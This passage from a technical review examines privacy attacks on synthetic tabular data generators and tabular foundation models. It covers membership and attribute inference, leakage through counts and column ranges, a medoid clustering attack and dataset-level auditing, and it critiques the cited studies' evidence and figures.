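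The attacks also depend on different information in the release. Suppose a decision tree in Synthpop groups five people's training records together. One of them, the target, earns over $50,000, and the other four earn less. A synthetic person assigned to this group has a one in five chance of getting a high income. An attacker who guesses the most common income in the group will guess "low" and be wrong about the target, as they would have been if the generator had never used her record.

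A membership attacker already knows that the target has a high income and only needs to check whether the release has more people like her than expected. In this example, the group would have no high earners without her record, so one or two synthetic high earners are evidence that she was a member. A record can therefore noticeably change a release without changing the best guess about any of its fields. The membership attack also combines small changes in up to 100,000 counts, while the income attack produces only one yes-or-no answer.

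Counting alone does not seem to be enough. Golob and colleagues tested an older attack, which looks for the hidden incomes that best fit the release's counts of three-column combinations. Its gap on 1,000 Adult records, averaged over all the generators, was 4.0 points, compared with 5.5 for a random forest. The attacker had no shadow tables from which to learn what counts to expect when the target is absent.

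The attackers' resources may also explain the difference. The income attacker has only the release and the target's known fields, while the attacker in Meeus and colleagues' work has the target's complete record and everything needed to train shadow generators. Neither team tested an attacker with the other's resources and goal, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better-informed attackers and how much from the easier question.

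Results on a different dataset weaken the claim that Synthpop does not memorise. Golob and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 California housing records, where every column is continuous. The attacker knew six columns and had to estimate three, including median income and house value. The table shows the errors of a random forest. Guessing the average for every record gives an error of about 0.24.

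| Release | Error, training records | Error, held-out records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Synthpop | 0.107 | 0.140 | 0.033 |
| ARF | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| TVAE | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.002 |

On these data, Synthpop's gap was as large as TabDDPM's. Synthpop has therefore moved from the group without a gap to the group with one, although Golob and colleagues say that the generators fall into the same groups as before. This may be because Synthpop takes its values from real records. It reveals very little when it reuses a yes-or-no answer, which thousands of people share, but more when it reuses a precise number, which few people share.

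The size of the gap also depended on the attack. With a simple linear method, it was only 0.001 for both generators. The researchers' attack, which adjusts its guesses using the synthetic records closest to the target, produced gaps of 0.112 for TabDDPM and 0.115 for Synthpop. They take this as evidence that an attack can detect memorisation well even if it estimates values badly. However, their attack's errors on held-out records were 0.270 and 0.306, worse than guessing the average. For a very noisy release, the researchers treat such errors as a sign that the attack has failed. The random forest result is more convincing because that attack worked on both groups.

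The differentially private generators show a similar conflict. Golob and colleagues call them "memorization-free" at every ε they tested. For MST with ε = 10, the gap was 1.0 points, with an interval from −3.3 to +5.3. Yet their earlier attack, MAMA-MIA, detected members somewhat better than chance at the same ε. That work also found that membership attacks on MST keep improving as ε rises to 1,000. They now explain that inferring membership requires only one bit of information about a person, while filling in a record requires many. This is a good explanation, but it contradicts their claim that the generators memorise nothing. Their test shows only that any effect on guesses about income was too small to detect.

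### Leakage without copying

IndHist, the simplest generator in the experiments of Stadler and colleagues, shows why a gap of zero cannot rule out memorisation. It draws every column independently, so any copy of a real record in its output occurs by chance.

If income is unrelated to age, education or any other field in a generator's output, an attacker could not use that output to fill in a hidden income. The attacker would score about 50 both on people in the training data and on everyone else, so the memorisation gap would be zero by construction. The shadow-model attack still detected some outliers, with a membership advantage of more than 0.68 for one person in the Adult data.

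Population structure does not help an attacker win the membership game, so the experiments show memorisation in the broad sense. That memorisation could have happened in more than one way, and a data holder would want to know which, because some are much easier to block than others.

One way a release can reveal membership is through the counts. If the target is the only one of 1,000 people with a certain occupation, the earlier calculation for a single count gives the attacker an advantage of 0.63. A unique value in a second column raises the advantage to 0.86, because at least one of the two values appears in 86% of the releases made with the target's record.

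The other route is through the column ranges. Suppose the generator divides hospital bills into 25 equal bins between zero and the highest bill in the training data, and spreads its synthetic bills evenly within each bin. Adding the patient with the $4 million bill raises the highest bill from $400,000 to $4 million, which widens each bin from $16,000 to $160,000. Nearly all the ordinary bills then fall into the lowest bin, where the synthetic bills average $80,000, about twice the true average. The patient has changed almost every bill in the synthetic table, so the attacker would detect the patient nearly every time.

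The published results do not show how much of the leak from IndHist came through each route, but on Adult it probably came mostly through rare categories. The attack there used correlations, which reflect how common each category is but should hardly change when the range of a numerical column is stretched. An advantage above 0.68 is more than a single unique category would provide in the example, but a person can have several rare categories.

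Ranges could matter more for the Texas hospital patients, three of whom were outliers because of extreme charges. The experiments with BayNet, PrivBayes and MST showed that learned ranges can expose people. To measure the effect for IndHist, however, someone would have to attack it twice, once with ranges taken from the training data and once with ranges and categories fixed in advance.

Fixing the ranges in advance would remove one route, but it would not protect a person with a unique occupation, because the count for that occupation would still be one if they were a member and zero if they were not. To protect that person, the data holder would have to merge rare categories or add noise to the counts.

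### Are synthetic records too close to real ones?

Other researchers argue that synthetic data leak information because they reproduce the overall shape of the training data, even when the generator has not memorised any individual. Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) tested this idea in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* with an attack that searches for dense regions in the generator's output.

1. The attacker draws many records from the generator.
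2. They convert the records to numbers on comparable scales.
3. They run a clustering algorithm to find groups of similar records, and discard any record that belongs to no group.
4. In each group they pick the most central record, called the medoid.

The attacker needs no real data and no knowledge of the generator. To judge the attack, the researchers measured the distance from each medoid to the closest real record, and counted the attack as successful on that medoid if the distance was below a threshold such as 0.1. They tested the attack on six generators and four datasets, including Adult, and concluded that the overlap between synthetic and real groups reveals membership.

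The experiment cannot support this conclusion because Mustaquim and colleagues trained every generator on the full dataset, which left no non-members for comparison. A medoid is chosen as a typical record from a crowded region, so it should be close to some real people's records in any large sample from the same population, whether or not the generator trained on them. With held-out records, the researchers could have checked whether the medoids were closer to the training data than to other real people's records.

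The experimental results suggest that the distances between synthetic medoids and real records mainly reflect population structure. On Adult, the medoids from PrivBayes, which is differentially private, were on average 0.027 from the nearest real record. The average was 0.066 for CTGAN, which has no such protection, and 0.291 for TabDDPM. If small distances were a sign of memorisation, PrivBayes would have memorised the most of the three. A more likely explanation for its small distances is that it reproduced the common types of people well.

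The summary of the results also conflicts with the detailed figures. It says that fewer than 10% of medoids from the private generators were within 0.1 of a real record on Adult and the Bank marketing dataset. But for PrivBayes on Adult, at least 90% of the medoids were within 0.052 of a real record, according to the reported distances.

The method is also badly suited to finding the people most at risk. Step 3 discards isolated synthetic records on the grounds that they add little information about memorisation, but isolated people were the easiest to detect in the shadow-model experiments. A real attacker also could not carry out the final measurement, which requires the training data, so they would have a list of typical synthetic people without knowing which were close to a particular member.

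A lookup score tested by Golob and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it is based only on members and so cannot show whether the search would have worked equally well on other people. It counts how often a simple search of the release finds the right value for someone in the training data. A correct result counts only if the value is rare and few people share the person's known fields. The score was 0.148 for Synthpop and 0.104 for TVAE, but only 0.089 for rank swapping, which had a far larger memorisation gap than either.

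### Recognising a dataset instead of a person

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a model can leak the structure of its training data. A tabular foundation model is trained on many tables about different subjects. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it predicts the labels of the other rows without further training. The researchers asked whether an outsider can tell if a particular table was in the training data.

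Their auditor can only send tables to the model and read its predictions. A single measure, such as the average loss on the table, barely separates training tables from others. The auditor therefore alters the table in 20 ways and records how the predictions change. For example, the auditor removes all the labelled rows, or includes rows with deliberately wrong labels. A model trained on the table may be less affected by the wrong labels, while a model that was not trained on it can only base its predictions on the labels provided. Combining these tests gives 678 numbers for each table, and the auditor trains a classifier on the numbers for tables already known to be in or out of the training data.

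The training tables may differ from the other tables in ways unrelated to the model. To measure this, Wahdany and colleagues repeated the audit on a model that had not trained on any of the tables, a test they call a blind baseline. If the audit can still tell the two groups apart, it must be detecting differences between the tables themselves.

| Model | Training tables | AUC | AUC on the blind baseline |
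|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 2.18 million real tables | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| TabDPT | 123 real tables | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| nanoTabPFN | 690,000 tables generated from artificial rules | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | Artificial tables, then 43 real ones | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The first model clearly retained information about its training tables, even though it had millions of them. The baseline of 0.69 shows why the comparison was necessary. The model's developers had trained it only on tables with more than 150 rows, so all the non-members were smaller. The researchers removed every measure related to size, but members and non-members still differed in other ways.

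They then trained new versions of nanoTabPFN to find out what causes the leak. Making the network 31 times larger had no effect. Reducing the number of artificial tables mattered only in the extreme case, where the AUC rose from 0.50 with 50,000 tables to 0.72 with 100. Training on real tables had the greatest effect, raising the AUC to 0.92.

In the last test, Wahdany and colleagues replaced each real table with a synthetic copy made with a Gaussian copula, a simple generator that preserves the distribution of every column and the correlation between every pair of columns. A model trained on these copies still had an AUC of 0.90. They infer that the signal can come from a table's overall statistics rather than from individual rows.

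The inference is reasonable, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports no blind baseline for this test. The real tables came from the same collection as those used for SAP-RPT-1-OSS, where the baseline was 0.69, so differences between the tables may again account for part of the 0.90. The paper also does not make clear whether the auditor queried the model with the original tables or the synthetic copies. Only a test with the originals would show that the owner of a real table can detect the use of a synthetic version of it.

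The test also does not separate memorising the people in a table from learning the structure of their population, because the non-members were other tables, often about other subjects. A model might recognise a table of heart patients because it has learned something about those exact patients, or because it has learned how age, blood pressure and medication are related in heart patients generally. An auditor could find out by dividing each table in half, training the model on one half, and testing whether it recognises that half better than the other.

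In either case, the audit detects whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. It could help a hospital prove that a company had used its records without permission. An insurer who ran the same audit would learn that the model was trained on the hospital's table, but not which patients were in it.
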